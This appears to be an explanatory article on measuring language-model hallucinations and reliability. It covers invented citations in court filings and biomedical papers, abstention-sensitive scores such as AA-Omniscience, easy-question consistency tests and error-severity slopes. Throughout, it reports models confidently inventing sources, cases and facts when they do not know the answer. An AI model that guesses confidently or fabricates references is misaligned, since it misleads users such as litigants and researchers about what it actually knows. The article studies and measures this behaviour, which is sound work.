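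Errors are also more frequent on less common subjects. GPT-5 invented something in 29% of its responses about Python, but in more than 60% of those about Scala and Elixir, which are much less widely used programming languages. In translation, the models hallucinated most in languages with little training data.

Reasoning lowered the average rate by 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 5 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, with a rate of 76.8% compared with 75.8%.

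More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Opus cited 46% more distinct sources at its highest setting than at its lowest.

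Random sampling barely affected how often these errors occurred. Opus had an average rate of 60.0% when it always chose the most likely token and 59.6% at a temperature of 1. The wrong details must often have been among the model's likely outputs, so truncating unlikely tokens would not remove them.

In law, medicine and academic research, error rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later. Most did not, so there may be other causes, such as follow-up questions that ask for finer detail. In programming the error rate fell, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

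### What web search fixes

Web search cut the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30%. On questions about academic papers, the share of its claims with a missing or miscited source fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%.

These two kinds of failure overlap, since a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the source failures from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but attribute something to it that it doesn't support:

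| Questions about academic papers | Source missing or miscited | Real source, unsupported statement | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search removed most of the bad references but left the share of misdescribed real sources almost unchanged. One reason is that finding a paper's title is easier than reading the paper, since many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

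Claude also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Opus had fewer unsupported statements. If so, Opus's lower rate may be partly due to citing sources that are easier to read.

On other questions, the benefit of search varied. Search halved GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in programming, but the model's rate on legal questions rose slightly, as did Opus's rate in programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

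### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist or the elevation of Mount Everbriar, which doesn't exist. Models abstained more often when the artwork or paper was invented, and gave wrong answers more often when it was real but obscure.

A possible explanation is that the training data contains nothing about an invented painting but a little about the obscure one, enough to make the question look answerable without supplying the answer. A guess then has some chance of being right, which ordinary scoring rewards. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain significantly more, especially on obscure facts, but made DeepSeek's models abstain less.

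A model's published hallucination rate can depend more on how often it abstains than on how much it knows. The clearest example is AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis.

### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions:

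$$\text{index}=100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

This is the same rule as a penalty of 1 point per error.

The test's hallucination rate is a separate figure with a different denominator. It is the share of questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}-\text{right}}$$

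Right answers don't appear in the denominator at all. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know, so it can be very different from the share of answers that are wrong. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two models illustrate this, next to an imaginary model that almost never answers:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% | 2% |
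| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 1% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% | 97% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | 54% | 76% | 33% |
| Hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it | 33% | 99% | 1% |
| Index | −4 | −51 | +1 |

The cautious model has by far the lowest hallucination rate, although a third of the answers it does give are wrong. Something similar may have happened in the real test. In mid-2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while the next lowest was 12%. A model that small is unlikely to know more than the leading ones, so its low rate probably comes mostly from abstaining.

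The newsletter by karozieminski reports a rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. This means that when GPT-5.5 didn't get the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. The share of all questions it answered wrongly was lower, and would be 43% if it got half of them right or about 22% if it got three quarters right.

Knowledge and caution can therefore improve separately. When the test appeared in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models had an index above zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this lead mainly to the model's accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

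Artificial Analysis has since included both accuracy on AA-Omniscience and avoiding hallucinations in its overall ranking of models. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, accuracy makes up 10% of the total in version 5.0 and avoiding hallucinations 5%. This gives developers some reason to make their models abstain, which a ranking based on accuracy alone does not.

### Repeating old experiments on new models

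Invented references were among the first errors that made chatbots notorious. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, then tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some still did. Turner (2026), in a commentary on their results, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented references in the leading models as at or approaching zero.

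This was one of 50 widely cited findings that Queen and Zou repeated on 20 models. The models came from eight developers, were released between July 2024 and September 2026, and included small and large ones. For each finding, Queen and Zou used the same set-up on every model and expressed the result as a fraction of the original effect:

$$e=\frac{\text{effect in the newer model}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

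They then fitted a trend line of $e$ against release date and read off its value on September 30, 2026. They counted a finding as "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. Those that expired were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text and inventing references. Models still invented the names of software packages and made errors on niche subjects, but less than before. Judge models' tendency to prefer their own writing was one of the three that became stronger. Most of the 50 findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

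The verdicts are coarse. If the measured effect is the share of citations that are fake, the finding would count as expired even if the trend line still predicted that 11% of citations were fake (a fifth of 55%). An expired effect can also remain strong in individual models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20. Queen and Zou's observation that fake citations were rare in the newest models is stronger evidence than the verdict.

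Choosing widely cited weaknesses may exaggerate how quickly errors disappear in general. Developers have heard of these weaknesses and have reason to fix them, and the prompts that reveal them may have entered the training data. Less famous errors may last longer. Confirming that a reference exists also doesn't show that it supports the sentence it follows, and lack of support was the most common failure on HalluHard.

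### How the three results fit together

A single model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose it cites a real source for each of 100 claims, but 25 misstate what the source says. Its rate of invented references is zero and its HalluHard rate is 25%. If it also answers 60 of 100 short questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 75%, because it gave a wrong answer to 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right.

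Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, without search, gave missing or faulty references for 38.6% of its claims on questions about academic papers, while Queen and Zou found that the newest models hardly ever invented references. Part of this difference is probably real progress, since Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and the newest of Queen and Zou's models from September 2026. But Fan and colleagues also counted real papers with wrong details as faulty, asked about many obscure papers, and required a citation for every factual statement, which made it harder for a model to say nothing. Nobody has run the latest models under both sets of rules, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes.

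Across these results, search and newer models have greatly reduced references to works that don't exist, while errors about obscure details have fallen less. The proofs about facts seen once in training give reason to expect such errors to persist in models that answer from memory, but they don't explain why a model with search misdescribes a source it has found.

### Free chatbots and legal citations

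Not everyone uses the newest models. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested eight generations of the models behind the free version of ChatGPT. They gave each model the same roughly 100 requests to draft legal documents, then checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against two legal databases.

Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase over earlier models. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

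The hallucination rate of 6.57% per citation is far below the 55% of 2023, but a legal document contains many citations. In a document with ten, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is about 49% if the errors are independent, and lower if they cluster in a few documents. A person without a lawyer who relies on a free chatbot faces a much higher risk than the results for leading models suggest.

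### Why incidents can rise while rates fall

The number of invented references that reach a court or a journal depends on more than the model:

$$\text{incidents}=\text{documents written with AI}\times\text{share with an invented reference}\times\text{share that nobody corrects}$$

If the share of documents with an invented reference fell from 50% to 2%, but people wrote 50 times as many documents with AI and checked them no more carefully, the number of incidents would double.

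Liu and colleagues, combining their own search with other tracking efforts, have identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations, some from lawyers and others from people representing themselves. This total is cumulative, so it could not fall even if new cases became rarer, and it omits filings whose false citations nobody noticed. But Liu and colleagues also report that such citations are appearing at an accelerating rate.

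Scientific papers allow a better measurement, because researchers can check all the references in a large collection automatically. A group led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University examined 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

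The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. They were spread unevenly. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical subject.

A reference counted as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of four large databases. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, a real title with a wrong identifier counted as an ordinary reference error. This definition is therefore much narrower than HalluHard's. CIDRAP also reports that the automated check had a precision of 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were false alarms.

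If those false alarms occurred evenly across the papers, there were about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That would be a large part of the 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers measured in 2023, but a very small part of the 56.9 in early 2026. The true increase would then be proportionally larger than the measured one.

Topaz's group found a similar but smaller rise in the physical sciences, engineering and computer science. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the group checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers and flagged 1,135, in 619 papers. Two experts examined 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The share of affected papers rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Physics had the highest rate over the whole period, at 25.6 per 10,000, and chemistry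 the lowest, at 4.3.

Most affected papers had only one or two suspicious references, but 27 papers had at least five each and together accounted for more than a third of all suspicious references. The check covered only references with a digital identifier, so it would have missed invented works cited without one.

Another audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and the biomedical archive that Topaz's group used. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. That is 36 times the number Topaz's group found in biomedical papers over more than three years, although the two audits examined similar numbers of references. Different collections and different rules for calling a reference invented probably account for most of the gap. The audits agree much more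 closely on the direction of change than on the number of invented references.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

None of these audits observed anyone using a chatbot, so the link to AI is indirect. The timing is consistent with a link, since the rate of invented references in biomedical papers was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, and papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Yin found more invented references in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. Yin also found more of them among small teams and early-career researchers.

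Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, may also have contributed. In the biomedical audit, two authors appeared on 11 papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use chatbots too, so the two explanations could both be true.

Topaz has also responded to the finding that the newest models rarely invent references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports his view that the rise in invented references in published papers probably comes from wider use of language models, including older ones. This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result, because a paper published in early 2026 could contain text that a free chatbot wrote in 2025, and the audits end before the newest models came out. If those models come into general use, the rate in published papers should eventually fall, but the data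 don't yet extend far enough to tell.

### Catching invented citations

Software can already detect most citations to works that don't exist. Liu and colleagues took 1,300 excerpts from legal documents, added errors of five kinds, and asked models to find them. GPT-5, with the ability to search legal databases and the web repeatedly, found these shares of each kind:

| Error | Share found |
|---|---|
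| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inexact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

It did worst on page numbers because free legal databases often leave out the official pagination. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original documents, all written before 2022. These figures don't include false alarms, which could outnumber the real errors in documents where nearly every citation is correct.

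When Topaz's group carried out the biomedical audit, publishers had not responded to the errors in 98.4% of the affected papers.

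## Easy questions asked many times

Language models sometimes get questions wrong that almost anyone could answer, such as adding two numbers or counting the mugs in a photograph. They may then answer the same question correctly on the next try. To measure such errors, researchers need a test with no mistakes in its answer key and need to ask each question more than once.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which users could fully trust a model. The researchers tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting text. They worded each task in 15 ways and used a survey to estimate how hard people would expect each question to be.

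The models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, but they also failed some of the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on easy science questions. Small changes in wording could also matter. For example, a model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but get "3913 + 92 =" right.

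Larger and more heavily trained models were also less likely to avoid answering, and gave more wrong answers instead. But Zhou and colleagues counted any reply that wasn't an answer as avoidance, including the irrelevant text that early models often produced. Part of the decline in avoidance therefore came from models learning to answer questions at all, not from models becoming less likely to say they didn't know. The researchers suggest that developers had rewarded high scores and penalized hedging, and that different training could give different results.

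Later evidence on avoidance is mixed. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, sent models more than 22,000 prompts about public services such as taxes and benefits and found that they rarely admitted not knowing, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. On SimpleQA, however, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half the questions. Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures on easy questions in slightly newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these examples can't show how common such failures are.

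### Removing faulty questions

Developers tend to stop using a test once models score 90% to 95% on it, because they assume that most of the remaining errors come from faults in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this assumption for fifteen such tests in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They gave 3,662 questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One mathematics problem, for instance, began with ten cattle stalls and later referred to twenty.

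They removed 352 of the 600 questions about images. Of the 3,062 text questions, they removed 310, or 10%, and corrected the answers to another 26. The three reading tests lost the largest shares, between 16% and 34% of their questions. The true number of faults may be higher, because they inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the key.

Faulty questions can greatly exaggerate a model's error rate. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the models made an average of 18.8 errors on the 300 original questions (6.3%), but only 4.3 on the 273 left after removing the faulty ones (1.6%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, faulty questions caused about half the errors. But in a test of what a pronoun refers to, 90% of the errors were the models' own mistakes.

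Faulty questions can also hide real errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5 of a test's 100 questions. A perfect model scores 95. A model that gets two of the sound questions wrong also scores 95 if it gives the key's wrong answer to two of the faulty ones. Someone who knows that about 5% of the key is wrong might conclude that both models are perfect.

These are the errors that eight of the 24 models made on the cleaned text questions:

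| Model | Mathematics (1,236 questions) | Logic (591) | Tables (173) | Reading (557) | Pronouns (195) | Total (2,752) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high reasoning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 25 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 6 | 2 | 0 | 40 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 33 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 65 |
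| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 22 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 23 | 14 | 33 | 27 | 135 |
| Mistral Small | 93 | 75 | 12 | 56 | 39 | 275 |

The best model was wrong on 0.5% of the questions and the worst on 10%. More capable models usually made fewer errors, with GPT-4o making about half as many as GPT-4o mini. This conflicts with a broad reading of Zhou and colleagues' title, though the two studies used different questions and models. Several models made no errors on the 421 questions in the three simplest mathematics sets, but by the 3/n rule their error rates could still be as high as 0.7%.

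Some of the real errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small) usually named the earlier one. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form. Each of the three models failed on over 85% of them, while other models had no trouble.

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up after a division that left no remainder. For example, it correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then added one because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It did this more often when the answer had few divisors, and about 20% of the time when the answer was prime. A model can therefore have a very low average error rate and still fail often on one narrow kind of question.

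Newer tests have faulty answer keys too. About 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, had wrong or misleading answers, according to an analysis by the research group FutureHouse reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

### Getting every try right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test made up of easy questions. They cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

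The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without web search or code. Their strictest score requires a model to answer each of the four prompts in a family correctly on four tries, or 16 right answers in a row.

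The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, and all five passed every family when one success in four tries was enough. When all 16 answers had to be right, they passed 85.8% of families on average. On this stricter measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%. Astra also did best on single tries, with 97.8%.

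Although 86% is well below 97%, it is much higher than it would be if errors were spread evenly. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every answer, independently of the others, its chance of getting 16 right would be

$$0.97^{16}\approx 61\%.$$

The models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families. If the wrong answers, 3% of the total, all fell in the 14% of families that failed, about 21% of the answers in those families would be wrong, or three or four out of 16. The model would then usually be right even in a typical failing family.

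Errors are concentrated in a minority of easy questions, so when someone asks a model many different ones, most are safer than the average error rate suggests. But a business that asks the same kind of question thousands of times could have an error rate near zero or near 20%, depending on the question.

These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because each original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. The models were available in May and June 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months, though choosing questions that older models had failed may have exaggerated it.

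People also got some of the questions wrong. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the best models. A rater with that accuracy and independent errors would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors are probably also concentrated on certain questions, so their score on the strict measure could be much higher.

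### Text and images

Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image and 228 are text only. Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects make up 23%.

Images are therefore harder for the models, even allowing for their larger share of the test. At least 73% of the wrong answers came from the 58% of prompts with an image. Each prompt with an image produced, on average, about twice as many wrong answers as a text-only prompt, or more if some of the remaining mistakes also involved images.

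### Lacking an ability or not always using it

A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to answer it, or may answer it correctly only some of the time. If a program can check the answers, trying again will fix an occasional failure, but it won't help a model that never gets the answer right.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, separate the two by asking each question in several wordings with the same meaning. They call the share of wordings a model gets right the question's accessibility, $A_q$. A question is absent if the model fails on every wording, reliable if it succeeds on every one, and brittle if it does some of each. For $k$ randomly chosen wordings, they then average two quantities over all the questions:

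$$\text{Access@}k=\text{mean of }\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big],\qquad \text{Reliable@}k=\text{mean of }A_q^k$$

When a question is asked in $k$ wordings, Access@k is the chance that at least one answer is right, and Reliable@k is the chance that all $k$ are right. Suppose one model always answers half the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong, while another has a 50% chance of being right each time it answers any question. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. With five wordings, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 but only 3% on Reliable@5.

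Real models also differ in this way. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had nearly identical average accuracy across wordings, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5. In about half of 118 pairs of models with similar averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders.

These are the shares of brittle questions for the median model in six tests:

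| Test | What it covers | Brittle questions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 6% |
| GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL | Mathematics and the use of software tools | 20–24% |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 37% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 55% |

On SimpleQA, every model failed on all wordings of most questions, which suggests that the models lacked the facts. In mathematics, the models got many questions right in one wording and wrong in another, so they had at least some of the ability they needed.

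The MMLU figure is harder to interpret because a model can answer correctly by chance. If a model picked one of four options at random for each of eight wordings of a question, it would get at least one right 90% of the time, and the question would look brittle even though its answers were random.

Even one faulty rewording could also make a reliable question look brittle, because the measure requires every answer to be right. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. People agreed with these checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. If the remaining 2.5% or so were all bad wordings that had passed, about 18% of questions with eight wordings would contain at least one. This estimate is pessimistic, and a model may give the expected answer to a bad wording anyway. Faulty rewordings also can't explain why some models with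 similar accuracy on the same GSM8K wordings differed by up to 11 percentage points in their share of reliable questions.

Random sampling explains only part of the inconsistency. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Answers to different wordings also differed more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. Testing a model by repeating one prompt therefore tends to overestimate its reliability for people who word the question differently.

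A model can also fail to complete a task on some runs. *Beyond accuracy*, a medical-education study, ran twelve models three times each on an assessment task. Several made no mistakes on the runs they finished but failed entirely on at least one other. Someone who ran each model only once could have ranked these among the best.

### The same questions every day

In daily chatbot use, the right answer to a question can also change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026, then manually assessed repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to the rules on voter ID. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

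TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes some of the errors made by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact asked them when England last won a major football trophy. Several gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years. These chatbots could evidently find the right answer but did not always do so, perhaps because they searched the web on some days and relied on memory on others, or because their developers had updated them.

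Other errors look more like the result of missing information. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model trained before July would have had to look this up to answer correctly.

A third kind of error was faulty reasoning from correct figures. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On August 4, Gemini took the total through August 1 (14,526) and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The result, 12,210, was wrong because it still included the arrivals on August 1. Most of the other answers to this question were right.

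An earlier trial by Full Fact came closer to testing whether chatbots lacked information. From February 2026, its reporters asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing articles that debunked them, and asked again afterward. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the chatbots misidentified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real.

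After publication, some chatbots switched to correct answers, often citing Full Fact's article, which suggests that they had lacked the information before. Others stayed wrong, so having the article online was not enough to correct them. The trial had no comparison group of claims without an article, and other outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime. The questions in both tests were too few and too deliberately chosen to give an error rate for ordinary use.

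### What more reasoning fixes

Reasoning helps most with calculation. On Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned set of 268 high-school mathematics questions, GPT-4o made 22 errors, while the reasoning model o1 made two at its medium setting and one at its highest. These two models differ in other ways too, but Faghih and colleagues found a similar benefit when they switched reasoning on and off in six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. On GSM8K, reasoning raised accuracy, but it raised the share of questions that each model got right in every wording by more.

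On MMLU, reasoning made the models less consistent. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share of reliable questions fell by 10.9. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.2 points in accuracy but lost 4.4 points in reliable questions. Some of this loss may come from decoding. Faghih and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, and Pipis and colleagues found that small reasoning models often get stuck in loops when sampling has little or no randomness. Looping can't be the whole explanation unless it is much more common on MMLU than on GSM8K.

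Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. In the older image test that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, o1 made ten errors on 248 questions at its highest reasoning setting and six at its medium one, a difference that could easily be chance. Reasoning likely helps less with images because later steps build on what the model has already taken from the image. If it has counted five mugs instead of four, correct reasoning from that count will still give a wrong answer.

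A model with suitable tools can inspect the image again, but this doesn't always help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools to examine the images, and ran each question three times. These questions are much harder than the ones in Humanity's First Exam, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered only 103 of them correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same (60% vs. 59%).

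## Scoring severity in 21 open models, and forecasting rare errors

Most tests mark an answer simply right or wrong. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, instead scored how wrong each answer was. A language model wrote 10,000 questions on eight subjects, including law, finance and biology, at five levels of difficulty. Wang put them to 21 models that anyone can download, and two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5:

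| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 0.5–1 | Imprecise, but the gist is right | A wrong middle name |
| 1.5–2 | Moderate factual error | The wrong year for a major event |
| 2.5–3 | Would mislead a typical reader | The wrong law cited in answer to a legal question |
| 3.5–4 | Confident invention | A court case that never took place |

Wang averaged the two judges' scores unless they differed by more than a point, in which case a third judge scored the answer and Wang took the median. Depending on the model, between 50% and 66% of answers scored above zero. These rates are high partly because they include trivial slips and partly because Wang designed many of the harder questions to provoke made-up answers.

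### A slope from earthquake statistics

Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, and seismologists use a slope, $b$, to describe how quickly the number falls as magnitude rises. Wang applies the same formula to severity:

$$\log_{10}N(m)=a-b\,(m-m_{\min})$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, $a$ is a constant, and $m_{\min}$ is a cutoff below which errors are ignored. If $b$ is 1, a model with 1,000 errors of severity 1 or more has 100 of severity 2 or more and 10 of severity 3 or more. If $b$ is 0.5, the last two counts are 316 and 100. A smaller $b$ means a heavier tail, in which severe errors make up a larger share of the errors above the cutoff.

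The estimate of $b$ depends only on the average severity $\bar m$ of those errors:

$$\hat b=\frac{\log_{10}e}{\bar m-m_{\min}+0.25}$$

The 0.25 is half a step on the scale. Suppose a model has ten errors at or above a cutoff of 2.5. Seven score 2.5, two score 3 and one scores 3.5. Their average is 2.7, so $b$ is 0.434/0.45, or 0.97.

Wang's main claim is that models with nearly equal error rates can have very different slopes. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Wang reports 85 such pairs using "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers. But the largest human study the paper describes covers only 519 answers, so it is unclear where the other scores came from.

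### Comparing slopes with different cutoffs

Wang chose a separate cutoff for each model, the one at which the formula best fitted that model's scores. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Error rate | Slope $b$ | Cutoff | Errors at or above the cutoff | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 5,548 | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% | 0.94 | 2.5 | 131 | 1.4% |
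| Ministral-14B | 59.3% | 0.99 | 2.5 | 231 | 2.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.8% | 1.04 | 3.0 | 371 | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 1.20 | 2.5 | 107 | 1.1% |

The paper's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. It gives both an error rate of 58.6%, with slopes of 0.66 and 1.12 respectively, which match the paper's results for an earlier set of about 4,000 questions. However, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 describes all its errors, while the slope for Ministral-14B describes only errors scored 2.5 or higher.

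The two models made severe errors about equally often. In the earlier set, each had 17 errors of severity 3 or more, a rate of about 4,260 per million answers. With a cutoff of 2.5 for both, the published counts give slopes of 0.93 and 1.12. These slopes are estimated from only 44 and 73 errors, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

A model with a heavier tail can still make fewer severe errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a slightly heavier tail, measured by slope, than Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. But 1.4% of DeepSeek's answers had an error of 2.5 or more, while 3.9% of Gemma's had an error of 3 or more. The slope describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases, but a user's risk also depends on how many errors the model makes overall.

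The broader claim that models with similar error rates can differ in the severity of their errors still holds. With a cutoff of 2.5 for every model, 27 pairs had similar error rates but clearly different slopes, though with a cutoff of 3 only two did. Simple counts of severe errors are more convincing than the slopes. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma-3-4B had almost the same error rate, but Gemma made at least 3.5 times as many severe errors.

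### Do larger models have heavier tails?

Wang also reports that among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, larger models have heavier tails. Across 14 dense models, the rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller slope. With human ratings for 11 models, the correlation was −0.86.

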